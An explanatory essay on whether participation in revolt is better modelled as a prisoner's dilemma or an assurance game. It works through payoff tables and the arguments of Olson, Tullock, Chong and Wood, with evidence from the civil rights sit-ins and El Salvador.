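# Is Revolt a Prisoner's Dilemma or an Assurance Game?

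## What are the two games, and how can one tell them apart?

A revolt's success depends on how many people take part, and no one controls what the others decide. People who would all gain from an uprising often stay at home anyway, and social scientists have two main explanations. One is free riding, which means enjoying the result of a collective effort without contributing to it. The fall of a hated government is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they helped bring it about, so each person would rather let others take the risk. The other explanation is a lack of assurance. People would gladly join a revolt if enough others did, but nobody wants to act alone and nobody can be sure that the rest will join.

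Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has a standard model for each explanation. The prisoner's dilemma models free riding, and the assurance game, which many writers call the stag hunt, models lack of assurance. The two look alike from outside, since in both cases people are discontented in private but don't protest. In an assurance game, expecting others to protest can be enough to bring people out, but in a prisoner's dilemma they will stay home even then, unless someone changes the rewards and penalties.

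### Two neighbours

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, such as danger, pride, and life under the next government.

Suppose you and a neighbour must each decide whether to revolt. If you both revolt, you each get 3. If neither of you does, you each get 1. A lone rebel gets 0. The games differ only in the payoff to someone who abstains while the other revolts, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game. In each cell below, your payoff comes first and your neighbour's second.

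| Prisoner's dilemma | Neighbour revolts | Neighbour abstains |
|---|---|---|
| You revolt | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You abstain | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Assurance game | Neighbour revolts | Neighbour abstains |
|---|---|---|
| You revolt | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| You abstain | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(With only two people the 4 looks odd, because it is hard to see how one rebel could win so much for somebody else. It makes more sense if "the neighbour" stands for everybody else in the country.)

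In the prisoner's dilemma, abstaining gives you 4 instead of 3 if the neighbour revolts, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour abstains. Abstaining is therefore a dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the others do, so you don't need to guess the neighbour's intentions. If the neighbour revolts with probability p, revolting is worth 3p to you on average and abstaining is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, which is always 1 more. You both abstain and get 1 each, though you would each have got 3 if you had both revolted. Both abstaining is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950. The name comes from a story about prison sentences that, according to the same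 entry, Albert Tucker later added to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists.

In the assurance game, your best choice depends on p, how likely you think your neighbour is to join. Revolting is still worth 3p, but abstaining is now worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so revolting is better only if p is above one half. There are two equilibria, one in which both neighbours revolt and one in which neither does. Both neighbours prefer the first, but the second is just as stable once each expects the other to stay at home.

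The older name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. *Why cultural distance can promote* points out that in the classic version the hare hunter gets the same modest meal whatever the partner does. The assurance game above differs slightly, because an abstainer gets 2 when the other player revolts and only 1 when nobody does. People who stay at home still benefit from a revolt by others, but they would benefit more by joining it.

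### The question that separates them

The two tables differ only in the abstainer's payoff when the other player revolts. The economist Amartya Sen drew the distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967), an article about how much a society ought to save. He called the many-person prisoner's dilemma the "isolation paradox" and its counterpart the "assurance problem". Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, restates both games and locates the whole difference in what a player prefers when everybody else cooperates. Revolt is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if a person would rather stay at home when everyone else revolts, and an assurance game if not.

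The lone rebel's payoff doesn't distinguish the two games, even though the fear of being alone is what people in unfree countries talk about. The lone rebel gets 0 in both tables, 1 less than under universal quiet. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "fear" for the loss from cooperating alone rather than joining in general defection, and "greed" for the gain from exploiting a cooperator rather than cooperating too. Both words refer to differences between payoffs, not to feelings. Fear is 1 in both games, but greed is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in the assurance game.

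Harsher punishment of lone rebels doesn't help to tell the games apart either. Lowering a lone rebel's payoff from 0 to −3 leaves both games the same in kind, though it raises the break-even belief in the assurance game from 50% to 80%. So "I won't go, because nobody else will" is weak evidence of which game is being played, since a would-be free rider can say it sincerely too. It would be more informative to learn whether people would join if the square were full, but in a quiet country nobody has seen a full square, and people risk nothing by promising to join a crowd that doesn't exist.

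Which game people are in depends only on the order of the payoffs; their sizes matter for break-even beliefs. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* gives the orders in the usual letters: T (temptation) for abstaining while the other acts, R (reward) for acting together, P (punishment) for both abstaining, and S (the sucker's payoff) for acting alone. The prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S, and the assurance game has R > T > P > S. In *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (1996), the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn describes how the first can become the second. As joint effort comes to yield disproportionately more than partial effort, the outcomes in which only one acts lose value, and the game changes once T drops below R.

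### Chicken

Both games assume that acting alone is worse than general quiet. If the lone rebel's payoff rises from 0 to 2, making it better than general quiet, and the free rider still gets 4, the game becomes Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants someone else to act but would act if nobody else did. It has two equilibria, each with one neighbour revolting and the other watching, and the difficulty is settling who revolts.

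*The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) discusses a version with many players, the "best-shot" public good, in which one provider is enough and all that person's friends share the benefit. Some tasks in a revolt look like this, such as printing a leaflet, where one person has to do it and a second printer adds little.

Two questions therefore sort four games, as long as everybody would prefer a general revolt to general quiet:

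| | Would not revolt alone | Would revolt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay at home if everyone else revolted | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| Would join if everyone else revolted | Assurance game | "Privileged" game |

Heckathorn named the privileged game after a term used by the economist Mancur Olson. People in this game revolt whatever the others do, so there is no dilemma to explain. There is also no dilemma where people like the government enough to prefer that nobody revolts. Some streets are empty for that reason, not because of free riding or a lack of assurance.

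### From two people to a crowd

In a crowd, some of the others may revolt while the rest abstain, which can't happen when there is only one other player. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), covers these cases by plotting the payoff to each of two choices against the number of other people who make the cooperative one. The payoffs above can be plotted the same way if we assume they change linearly with x, the share of the others who revolt. A rebel then gets 3x in both games, while an abstainer gets 1 + 3x in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 + x in the assurance game.

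In the prisoner's dilemma, the abstainer's payoff line is always exactly 1 above the rebel's. In the assurance game, the lines cross at one half, and each person does better by abstaining below that point and by rebelling above it.

Schelling also asks how large a group must be before its members gain by acting together, even if nobody else follows. In both games it is about a third of the population, because a rebel's payoff, 3x, reaches 1 (the payoff under general quiet) when x is one third. If 40% revolt in the assurance game, the rebels are better off than if nobody had risen, but each would do even better by quitting, because revolt sustains itself only from one half. Schelling saw an element of the prisoner's dilemma in this range between a third and a half, so free riding can be a problem in an assurance game too, until half the population has joined.

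Which game people are in can depend on the size of the population. Suppose the payoffs depend on the number of people who revolt rather than their share of the population, so that the lines cross at 50 other rebels in a town of 101. A village of 40 with the same lines can't reach the crossing, and it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Each villager would get 1.17 if everyone revolted and 1 if nobody did, but 1.39 by staying at home while the other 39 revolted. In a hamlet of 30, even a unanimous revolt would leave people worse off than if nobody revolted. Schelling called the many-person prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium" because it can be an assurance game with too few people in it.

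Most accounts of revolt include a minimum number of participants below which the attempt fails, and straight lines leave this out. Suppose 100 people could revolt and the revolt's success threshold is 60, meaning it needs 60 participants to succeed. (A person's own threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does.) In a failed revolt, a rebel gets 0 and an abstainer gets 1. In a successful one, a rebel gets 3, and an abstainer gets 4 in the prisoner's dilemma or 2 in the assurance game. If 58 or fewer others join, the revolt fails whatever the next person does, and joining lowers that person's payoff by 1. If exactly 59 others join, the next person is pivotal, meaning that their decision determines whether the revolt succeeds, and they get 3 by joining instead of 1 by abstaining. If 60 or more others join, the revolt succeeds either way, and the choice is the one in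 the test question, between 3 for joining and either 4 or 2 for abstaining.

With a sharp threshold, then, the game is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma. Abstaining is no longer best in every case, and a revolt of exactly 60 people, all of them needed, would be an equilibrium. In a large crowd this hardly matters. A pivotal person gains 2 by joining and anyone else loses 1, so joining is worthwhile only for those who put their chance of being pivotal above one third, and few people among thousands could believe that. Real rebels usually know even less. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) treats the number needed as random and hidden, and group sizes as hidden too, because that is closer to many actual cases.

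In the assurance game, a person is better off joining the revolt if they think it is more likely than not to succeed, ignoring the remote chance that their own participation decides the outcome.

### Complements and substitutes

Research on protest often uses another pair of terms. Choices are strategic complements if expecting more people to take part makes a person more willing to take part, and strategic substitutes if it makes a person less willing. *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (2022) gives these definitions for political protest and classes the free-riding arguments of Olson and Gordon Tullock as arguments for substitutes.

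*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) models attacks on a regime as complements. Citizens attack when their private estimate of the regime's strength falls below a cut-off. Having more partisans, who attack no matter what, raises that cut-off, so citizens who think the regime is fairly strong also attack and add to the pressure.

The test question is which choice is better when everyone else takes part. "Complements" and "substitutes" describe how the advantage of one choice over the other changes as participation grows, so substitutes should not be equated with the prisoner's dilemma, or complements with the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma above, abstaining is better by 1 whatever the neighbour does, so the choices are neither complements nor substitutes. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma if the free rider's payoff changes from 4 to either 5 or 3.5. At 5, the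 advantage of abstaining grows from 1 to 2 when the neighbour revolts, so the choices are substitutes. At 3.5, the advantage shrinks from 1 to one half, so they are complements.

Schelling gave examples of both kinds. The more whalers respect a quota, the more whales are left for a captain who ignores it. But when shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, each owner's share falls as more of them pay, though however many pay, an owner may still do better by using the light for free.

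The connection is tighter for the other games. In a two-person assurance game the choices have to be complements, because revolt goes from the worse choice to the better one when the neighbour joins. In two-person Chicken they have to be substitutes, because revolt goes from the better choice to the worse one. So if people lose interest in a protest on hearing that many others will come, that counts against a pure assurance game, but it doesn't establish a prisoner's dilemma, since Chicken would produce the same reaction.

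A crowd can also show both patterns. Schelling's example is a committee meeting, which is pointless to attend without a quorum, worth attending when one's presence might make the quorum, and unnecessary to attend once enough others are there. The aim of a movement may also matter. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) summarises a model by Shadmehr in which protesters' actions are substitutes when their goals are modest and complements when they seek to overthrow the whole order.

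The discussion so far has assumed that everyone has the same payoffs, but real crowds are mixed. *Heterogeneous situations with PD, AG, and CG players*, from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), considers people with assurance payoffs dealing with people with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, such as when herders and farmers depend on the same resource. Members of one group can then answer the test question differently. Suppose 60% of a large population would free ride and 40% would join if at least half of the others did. Even if all the willing turned out, they would fall short of half, so those who understand the numbers stay home, and the streets are as empty as if everyone were a free rider.

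## Why have economists held that revolt is a prisoner's dilemma?

The economists' case began as an argument about trade unions and lobbies. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group won't act together to advance a shared interest unless somebody forces them or offers them something extra. This contradicted a belief common across the social sciences, that groups pursue their shared interests just as individuals pursue their own.

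Olson's model was a competitive market. Every producer in an industry would gain if all of them produced less and the price rose. But a producer who cuts output alone has less to sell and hardly raises the price, so they all keep producing. Each producer faces the same choice when a lobby asks for money to get the price raised by law, because those who paid nothing will also get the higher price. Olson used the state to show that devotion to a cause doesn't solve the problem. States can draw on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and everyone needs the law and order they provide, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

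Olson argued that a rational member who stops paying need fear that others will stop too, and that the organisation will collapse, only if the others would notice. In a large organisation, the loss of one person's dues adds nothing noticeable to anyone else's burden, so nobody else changes their plans. A friendly critic suggested that members pledge to contribute, with the scheme lapsing unless nearly everyone promised. Olson replied that people would still have no reason to promise unless their own promise decided whether the scheme went ahead. And if the scheme needed every promise, any member could hold out for a bribe.

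### The calculation

Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, turned this reasoning into a calculation about revolt. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, give a simplified version. Let V be what the fall of the regime is worth to one person, and let C be the cost that this person can expect from fighting, such as injury or prison. There are three possible situations:

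| Without this person, the revolt would | Payoff from fighting | Payoff from staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Win anyway | V − C | V |
| Just fail, but win if they join | V − C | 0 |
| Fail either way | −C | 0 |

Fighting costs the person C in every row, and it brings them V only in the middle one, where they are pivotal. If p is the probability of being pivotal, a self-interested person should fight only if

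p × V > C.

The chance that the revolt wins anyway has dropped out, because the person then gets V whether they fight or not. So if p and C stay the same, growing confidence in victory gives nobody a reason to join. (The earlier example of a revolt that needed 60 people follows the same rule, with V at 3 and C at 1.)

Suppose a country has a million adults, and the fall of the regime would be worth $100,000 to each. In Shadmehr's model in *Protest Puzzles*, a citizen who is indifferent between joining and not joining regards every possible turnout among the others as equally likely, and only one of those turnouts makes that citizen pivotal. With a million citizens, p is therefore one in a million, and p × V is 10 cents. If joining carries a 1% chance of a punishment that the person would pay $50,000 to avoid, C is $500. The regime's fall would have to be worth more than $500 million to this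 person for p × V to exceed C. Someone who expects the revolt to win or lose by a wide margin should put p far lower than one in a million.

Each person would be $99,500 better off if everyone fought and won, but each does better by staying at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the logic of collective action has the structure of a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

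Tullock concluded that people who join a revolution must expect something for themselves. The economist David Henderson explained in a summary for Econlib (2011) that a nasty government can punish individuals, while the benefits of its fall are spread over everyone, so participants need a benefit tied to their own participation, such as a job in the new government. Olson called this a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that reaches only those who take part, or only those who do not. In the example, a private reward of $500 would be enough, even for somebody who didn't care about the regime, because the public benefit adds only 10 cents to the sum.

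### Marx's workers

Olson had already applied his argument to revolution, in a chapter on Karl Marx. Marx expected workers to recognise their common interest and overthrow capitalism. The sociologist C. Wright Mills took widespread political apathy as a sign that Marx had overrated how rational people are, but Olson thought the apathy might itself be rational. A worker would benefit from a workers' government whether or not they fought for it, so a rational worker will not risk their life to start a revolution. Olson found it natural that "Marxian" revolutions were the work of small conspiratorial elites who took advantage of weak governments, and he credited the theory behind them to Lenin and Trotsky rather than Marx.

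Jon Elster, one of the Marxists who took up the problem in the 1980s, ranked the free rider's outcomes in the same order as in the two-neighbour prisoner's dilemma. The best outcome is to abstain while everyone else acts, and the worst is to act alone. Elster also thought that solidarity could change the order, so that workers would want to join if others did.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan went further in 1979, arguing that workers have reason to abstain even if they want the revolution for the good of their whole class. His reason, quoted in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution* (Tännsjö, 2007), is that any one person's chance of tipping the balance is negligible. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued similarly about people who want the greatest benefit for everyone. The chance is so small that even a huge benefit to all, multiplied by it, is probably smaller than the losses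 from taking part.

Tännsjö objects that a tiny chance of helping millions of people can be worth taking, and the example above supports him. Someone who cares about all million citizens equally should count the benefit as $100 billion, not $100,000. A one-in-a-million chance of bringing that about is worth $100,000, which is 200 times the cost of joining. Joining is worthwhile for this altruist if the chance of being pivotal is at least 1 in 200 million, compared with 1 in 200 for a selfish person. Shadmehr answers the paradox similarly, by supposing that citizens put some value on one another's gains.

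Buchanan and Kavka would still be right if people were nearly certain of the result. Suppose that half the population must join, and everyone knows that each other person will independently join with a probability of 40%. The chance of a tie that one person could break is then so small that even an altruist should stay at home. Real rebels are rarely so well informed, and Tännsjö adds that the answer depends on how people themselves judge their chances, which only empirical research can show. The argument that revolt is irrational is therefore much stronger for selfish people than for altruists.

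In a later work, *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, Buchanan (2024) distinguishes free riding from lack of assurance and argues that an ideology can overcome both. Its moral commitments can lead people to override the calculation of costs and benefits, or never to make it. Ideology can also keep people from considering revolt by convincing them that the social order is natural or that they aren't oppressed. People who stay at home for this reason aren't free riding, because they haven't weighed whether to join.

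Holmstrom (1983), in *Rationality and Revolution*, rejected the economists' approach more broadly, disputing the view that rational behaviour consists in maximising utility. She pointed out that the Polish strikers of August 1980 began by demanding cheaper meat and ended by demanding what amounted to a restructuring of their society. She also considered the Polish struggles of 1956, 1970 and 1976 crucial to the successes of 1980–81. These cases fit badly with a model in which each person decides once whether to join a revolution and a failed attempt achieves nothing. Counting the satisfaction of acting on one's moral convictions as a private reward might save the model, but Holmstrom warned that the theory would then be compatible with any behaviour and so explain none of it.

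She also regarded rational-choice explanations as ideologically suspect. Defenders of the approach replied that it doesn't require people to be selfish, and that even if socialism would be rational for workers as a class, each worker still needs a reason to take part. Pointing this out doesn't defend capitalism, since every organisation has to give people reasons to do what it needs from them. The reply is sound, but if rational people can have any goals, the conclusion that they will stay at home depends on what they want as well as on their rationality.

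### The premises that do the work

The argument relies on three premises: one person's effect on the outcome is negligible, taking part brings no private reward, and the burden on each participant does not fall as more people join.

Whether one person's effect is negligible depends on the size of the group. If 100 people live on an estate and want to drive out its owner, the same method puts each person's chance of being pivotal at 1 in 100. With a benefit of $100,000 each, that chance is worth $1,000, so even a selfish person should accept a cost of $500. Once the group reaches 200, the chance is worth no more than the cost, and joining no longer brings a net gain. Olson accepted that small groups may act voluntarily, though he expected them to do less than would be best for their members. This matters for large revolts as well, because they often consist of small groups. Tännsjö notes that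 a person may be crucial to a small group, which may be crucial in its region, which may decide the national outcome. A rebel is also not always as replaceable as a voter, because few people may be able to do a particular job.

Private rewards can draw people into a revolt of any size, but somebody has to provide them. Courtois and colleagues discuss Samuel Popkin's 1979 study of Vietnam, where political and religious organisations, including the Communist-led Viet Minh, helped peasants in court and got their rents reduced, but only if they joined. These rewards may explain why peasants joined an existing organisation, but not why anyone took the risk of building one before it had rewards to offer. Courtois and colleagues call this the "first-mover paradox".

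The cost of joining may also depend on turnout. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, points out that a government can punish rebels only if it survives, and that it is less likely to survive as more people turn against it. The $500 cost in the example assumed that the government was certain to survive. If the crowd is so large that the government has only a 10% chance of surviving, the expected cost falls to $50. That is still far more than 10 cents, so the lower cost alone doesn't lead self-interested people to join. But if people would also feel pride in having taken part, and value that pride at $100, they will stay at home while the crowd is small and join once it is large, which makes revolt an assurance game.

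### What the argument predicts

If the premises hold, people in a large country won't revolt for the sake of the public benefit, however badly their government treats them. If the regime were twice as harmful, so that its fall was worth $200,000 to each person, the value of joining would rise only from 10 cents to 20. Misery should therefore be a poor predictor of where revolts break out, and Apolte considers this the most robust of Tullock's conclusions.

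Popkin's study offers some support. Peasants in the Vietnamese provinces of Nghệ An and Hà Tĩnh rebelled during a famine in 1930–31. A worse famine had killed thirty thousand people there at the turn of the century without causing widespread protest, so misery alone was evidently not enough. Popkin attributed the difference to organisation, "particularly communication and coordination", since more than three hundred Communists were active there by 1930. However, people would also need communication and coordination if they were willing to revolt but unsure that others would join them, so the comparison doesn't favour the prisoner's dilemma over the assurance game.

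Tullock also expected most overthrows to be coups by insiders, who can affect the result and can hope for office afterwards. Henderson saw confirmation of this in January 2011, during the Tunisian revolution, when the news reported that Mohamed Ghannouchi, who had served the fallen president for almost twenty years, would form the next government. But who takes office after a revolution doesn't explain why ordinary people joined it, and few of the Tunisians in the streets can have expected a post.

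Revolutions do happen, which is a problem for this argument. Olson played this down by citing the historian Crane Brinton, who had found that surprisingly few people carried out the major revolutions. Courtois and colleagues maintain instead that vast numbers of people carried them out. Both may be right, since a small share of a large country's population is still a great many people. Nearly all of them had a negligible effect on the result.

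Private ambition doesn't obviously explain why leaders revolt either. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience of young workers in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. He would be unlikely to say this if he were fighting for a position in the next government. The economist James Buchanan, Tullock's co-author, conceded in 1987 that revolutionaries were among the hardest cases for rational-choice theory. When large crowds revolt, either at least one of the three premises is false for many of the people in them, or those people are not self-interested in the way the argument assumes.

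## What would make revolt an assurance game instead?

In the two-neighbour prisoner's dilemma, someone who joins a neighbour's revolt gets 3 and someone who free rides on it gets 4. The game becomes an assurance game if something makes joining better than free riding without also making it worthwhile to revolt alone. People may dislike exploiting others' sacrifices, or expect to need their neighbours' help later. They may also enjoy having helped to win, or feel safer in a large crowd.

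### Guilt about free riding

In a blog post, *Assurance game* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Little quotes Sen's view that the selfish calculator of economic theory is "close to being a social moron". Little suggests that many people are "conditional altruists", who will do their share for a group if they are confident that enough others will do theirs. They know they could benefit without contributing, but think that would be unfair.

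Suppose you feel guilty if you stay at home while your neighbour fights, and this guilt lowers the free rider's payoff from 4 to 4 − g. The other three payoffs stay the same. If g is more than 1, you would rather join a neighbour who revolts than stay at home. Revolting is then the better choice if you think your neighbour's chance of revolting is above 1/g, which is 50% if g is 2 and 25% if g is 4. If g is 1 or less, revolting is never the better choice, however sure you are that your neighbour will revolt.

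Guilt makes revolt an assurance game only if it is guilt about exploiting the people who revolt. If you felt just as guilty about staying at home when nobody revolted, your payoff in that case would also fall, to 1 − g. With g above 1, you would then revolt even if you were alone, which makes this the privileged game, where nobody needs assurance that others will join.

Elster based his account of working-class solidarity on conditional altruism, as the sociologist Erik Olin Wright explained in a 2008 lecture, *Rationality, Solidarity and Class Struggle*. In this account, caring about fellow workers matters because it makes free riders feel guilty, which works like a fine. Caring isn't enough by itself to make someone strike, because one striker does so little for the others. And guilt doesn't protect a lone striker, so even altruistic workers need to know what the others will do.

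Solidarity can therefore fail because workers care too little or know too little about one another. Large factories may help with both. Depending on each other at work can make people care more, and working in one place makes it easier to predict what the others will do. Elster also calculated how much a trusted leader can reduce the communication needed. A leader known to a hundred people can ask each whether they would join and then tell each the answers, which takes two hundred exchanges. If all hundred had to consult one another in pairs, it would take about five thousand.

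Guilt varies between groups. Welsh coal miners seemed to have a great deal of solidarity, and Little contrasts them with groups that behave much as Olson expected.

### Meeting again

Even people with no conscience may need their neighbours' help after the revolt. If free riders lose future help worth h, their payoff falls from 4 to 4 − h. As with g, h has to exceed 1 to make revolt an assurance game.

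The cost can also come from playing the same game repeatedly. An uprising may happen only once, but strikes, boycotts and demonstrations recur. Suppose that after each round there is a 50% chance of another. You can "reciprocate", which means joining in the first round and continuing until your neighbour fails to join, or you can never join. The expected totals are:

| | Neighbour reciprocates | Neighbour never joins |
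|---|---|---|
| You reciprocate | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| You never join | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The repeated game is an assurance game, although each round is still a prisoner's dilemma. If the game lasts two rounds on average, exploiting a reciprocator yields an expected total of 5 (4 once, then 1 in each later round), while reciprocating yields 6 (3 in every round). With these payoffs, reciprocating is the better response to a reciprocator only if the chance of another round is above one third. Below that, the extra 1 from free riding today exceeds the expected loss from ending future cooperation.

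Elster doubted that repetition alone could reliably overcome free riding among selfish people. It is even harder in a crowd because, as Olson pointed out, people must notice a missing contribution before they can react to it. Someone also has to punish the free riders, which is itself a sacrifice for the common good.

The political theorist Michael Taylor argued that close-knit communities can manage this, because their members deal with one another constantly and can make life unpleasant for anyone who doesn't take part. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood studied peasants who supported the FMLN, the guerrilla movement in El Salvador's civil war, and concluded in *Insurgent Collective Action and Civil War in El Salvador* (Wood, 2003) that his argument fitted the country poorly. Coffee growing had displaced Indigenous communities, the repression of an uprising in 1932 had killed tens of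 thousands of people, and peasants with too little land had to travel far for work. About two thirds of the peasants in the areas she studied did not actively support the guerrillas. From about 1984 these nonsupporters could farm abandoned land there anyway, so free riding was possible and common.

### Chong and the civil rights movement

The political scientist Dennis Chong connected reputation to a movement's chances of success. In *Coordinating Demands for Social Change* (1993), he argued that mass protest movements resemble assurance games because whether it pays to join depends on how many others do. The public benefit of new laws would by itself create a prisoner's dilemma, but people who march can also earn the respect of friends, keep promises and protect their reputations.

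A weak movement can't offer much of this. Few people notice who came, and participants sacrifice a lot and achieve little. In a successful movement, joining can bring more than abstaining. For example, if respect from fellow protesters is worth 2 and only those who protest together receive it, the payoff for joint action rises from 3 to 5, while the free rider still gets 4. Supporters therefore try to coordinate, and turn out when they think the movement has enough popular support to be effective. They usually have to guess what others intend and how the movement will develop.

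Chong developed this argument by studying the American civil rights movement. A bus boycott does little damage unless nearly all the usual passengers take part, so each passenger has a reason to keep to it. In Selma, Alabama, people's commitments to one another made it harder to back out. In Greensboro, North Carolina, four students who had planned their protest together began the wave of sit-ins in 1960 by occupying seats at a lunch counter that refused to serve Black customers. Chong also considered the campaigns in Albany, Georgia, which stalled in 1962, and in Birmingham, Alabama, which won concessions in 1963.

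These cases show that such motives were present, but not how people who joined differed from people who didn't. *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why*, by the sociologist Michael Biggs, compares the two groups using a 1962 survey of students at Black colleges in the South. A quarter of the students had joined the sit-ins, and of those who joined, one in six had been arrested and one in three reported insults, threats or assaults.

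Biggs estimated that a typical student who thought most southern whites favoured strict segregation had a 35% chance of taking part, compared with 55% for one who thought fewer than half did. (About two thirds of whites favoured it, so the more optimistic students were wrong.) This supports Chong over Tullock, because in Tullock's calculation confidence in victory gives nobody a reason to join. The evidence isn't conclusive, because students who thought whites were friendlier may also have expected less violence.

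However, students' estimates of how many Black people favoured integration had no discernible effect. That fits poorly with an assurance game, in which expecting more allies should make people more willing to act, though people who favoured integration would not necessarily have joined a lunch-counter protest.

The survey gives mixed support to the idea that social ties push people into protest. Living in a dormitory made no significant difference. A typical Baptist student had a 45% chance of joining if they often went to church, compared with 73% if they seldom went. But students were almost twice as likely to join in cities where the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a network of activist churches, was present. Social pressure helps a movement only where the people applying it want the protest. In Birmingham, a minister who led an association representing 200 churches called the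 local activists' organisation too militant.

### A reward for having helped to win

People may enjoy taking part in a victory for its own sake. If that pleasure is worth b, the payoff for revolting together rises from 3 to 3 + b, while the free rider still gets 4. When b is greater than 1, revolt is an assurance game, and it is worth joining if the chance that the neighbour revolts is greater than 1/b. The formula for guilt was the same because only the difference in payoff between joining and abstaining affects the choice.

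*Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) includes a reward of this kind in a model of a population so large that no single person can change the result. Let θ be what the fall of the regime is worth to a person, k what the person loses by taking part, and γ the share of θ that the person receives only by taking part in a successful revolt. That share might be a privileged position under the new government or the satisfaction of having taken part.

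| | Revolt fails | Revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | −k | θ − k |
| Abstains | 0 | (1 − γ)θ |

Joining a successful revolt is better than watching it if γθ is greater than k. In the earlier example of a country with a million adults, the regime's fall was worth $100,000 to each person and joining cost $500, so γ has to be above 0.5%. If it is 1%, a participant in a successful revolt gains an extra $1,000, and joining is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of success above 50%.

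This also makes misery matter more than it does in Tullock's theory. If the regime were twice as harmful, the extra reward would be $2,000 and the break-even chance of success would fall to 25%. In the sit-in survey, students who remembered race relations as the worst imaginable had an estimated 52% chance of joining, compared with 26% for those who chose the middle of the scale. But misery isn't enough even in this model. People who expect nobody else to act will stay home however much they hate the government, so the model also has an equilibrium in which a revolution is certain not to happen.

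Wood's interviews are the best-known evidence that people value such a reward. She called it "pleasure in agency", which includes the self-esteem and pride that come from "the successful assertion of intention" (quoted in Morris and Shadmehr 2023, *Inspiring Regime Change*). In May 1991, members of a cooperative took over the Hacienda California, a large estate where they had been tenants, and twice blocked a commercial farmer who tried to enter. In *Insurgent motivations in El Salvador, 1987-96*, Wood writes that people who already had access to abandoned land still occupied properties because they took pride in asserting their interests and identity.

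The same passage describes a different motive, defiance. Taking part expressed outrage at the state's violence, which rebels valued even if victory was unlikely. Economists call this an expressive reward. A reward of e raises both of a rebel's payoffs, from 3 to 3 + e and from 0 to e. People never revolt if e is below 1, and they revolt whatever their neighbours do if e is above 1. Raising e therefore turns the original prisoner's dilemma directly into the privileged game, with no assurance game in between.

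An expressive reward can create an assurance game only if people already lose less by revolting when others revolt too. If the free rider gets 3.5 instead of 4, a person loses 0.5 by joining a neighbour but still loses 1 by revolting alone. An expressive reward of 0.75 then makes it worthwhile to join, but not to go first. If the free rider gets 5, a person loses 2 by joining a neighbour, and an expressive reward of 1.5 produces Chicken.

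Leaders may be able to change these rewards. In Morris and Shadmehr's model, a leader uses speeches and writings to attach pride to different levels of effort, and participants feel that pride only if the regime falls. If every contribution earned the same pride, everyone would make the smallest one, such as wearing a coloured wristband. So the leader has to attach more pride to greater effort. The most optimistic citizens then form a vanguard that makes the greatest effort, because they are the most confident of getting the reward. People can therefore be willing to join a revolt and still be tempted to leave the hard work to others.

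### Safety in numbers

Governments usually punish only some of the people who take part in a revolt. Suppose the police can arrest 100 protesters, and each protester would pay $50,000 to avoid arrest. The expected cost of joining is $5,000 in a crowd of 1,000, $100 in a crowd of 50,000 and $5 in a crowd of a million. The economist Timur Kuran included this effect in a 1989 model of revolution.

Yet safety alone can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the difference between 3 and 4 in the table is the risk of taking part, a perfectly safe crowd raises the rebel's payoff to 4, which only equals the free rider's. Rebels also need a private reward, as in Apolte's case of a government that may not survive to punish anyone. Somebody who would pay $100 for the pleasure of marching should join once they expect more than 50,000 people, even if they don't care who wins.

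Staying at home can also become more dangerous. If soldiers kill villagers whether or not they help the rebels, staying out of the revolt no longer protects them. Wood found that this led some Salvadoran peasants to flee with guerrilla units early in the war, but that many later went home or took refuge in towns and stopped supporting the guerrillas. For most of the war, the guerrillas could offer little protection in the areas she studied, so safety doesn't explain why people kept supporting them.

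### Does this solve the paradox or assume it away?

Shadmehr objects that psychological rewards don't resolve Tullock's paradox. Pleasure in agency is a selective incentive, and Tullock never denied that selective incentives can lead people to revolt. Expressive rewards imply that people who feel them strongly enough are no worse off overall for joining. Anyone who adds either reward to the payoffs is claiming that there was never a paradox.

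His own solution, the altruism described earlier, still treats the regime's fall as a purely public benefit. The total benefit to others grows with the population as fast as each person's chance of being pivotal shrinks, so the two effects cancel out. If people value a dollar for a fellow citizen at 1% of a dollar for themselves, each citizen's $100,000 gain is worth $1,000 to them, and some will accept costs of up to about $1,000 however large the country is. But this altruism doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. If everyone else revolts, the regime falls anyway, so an altruist who dislikes risk should stay at home.

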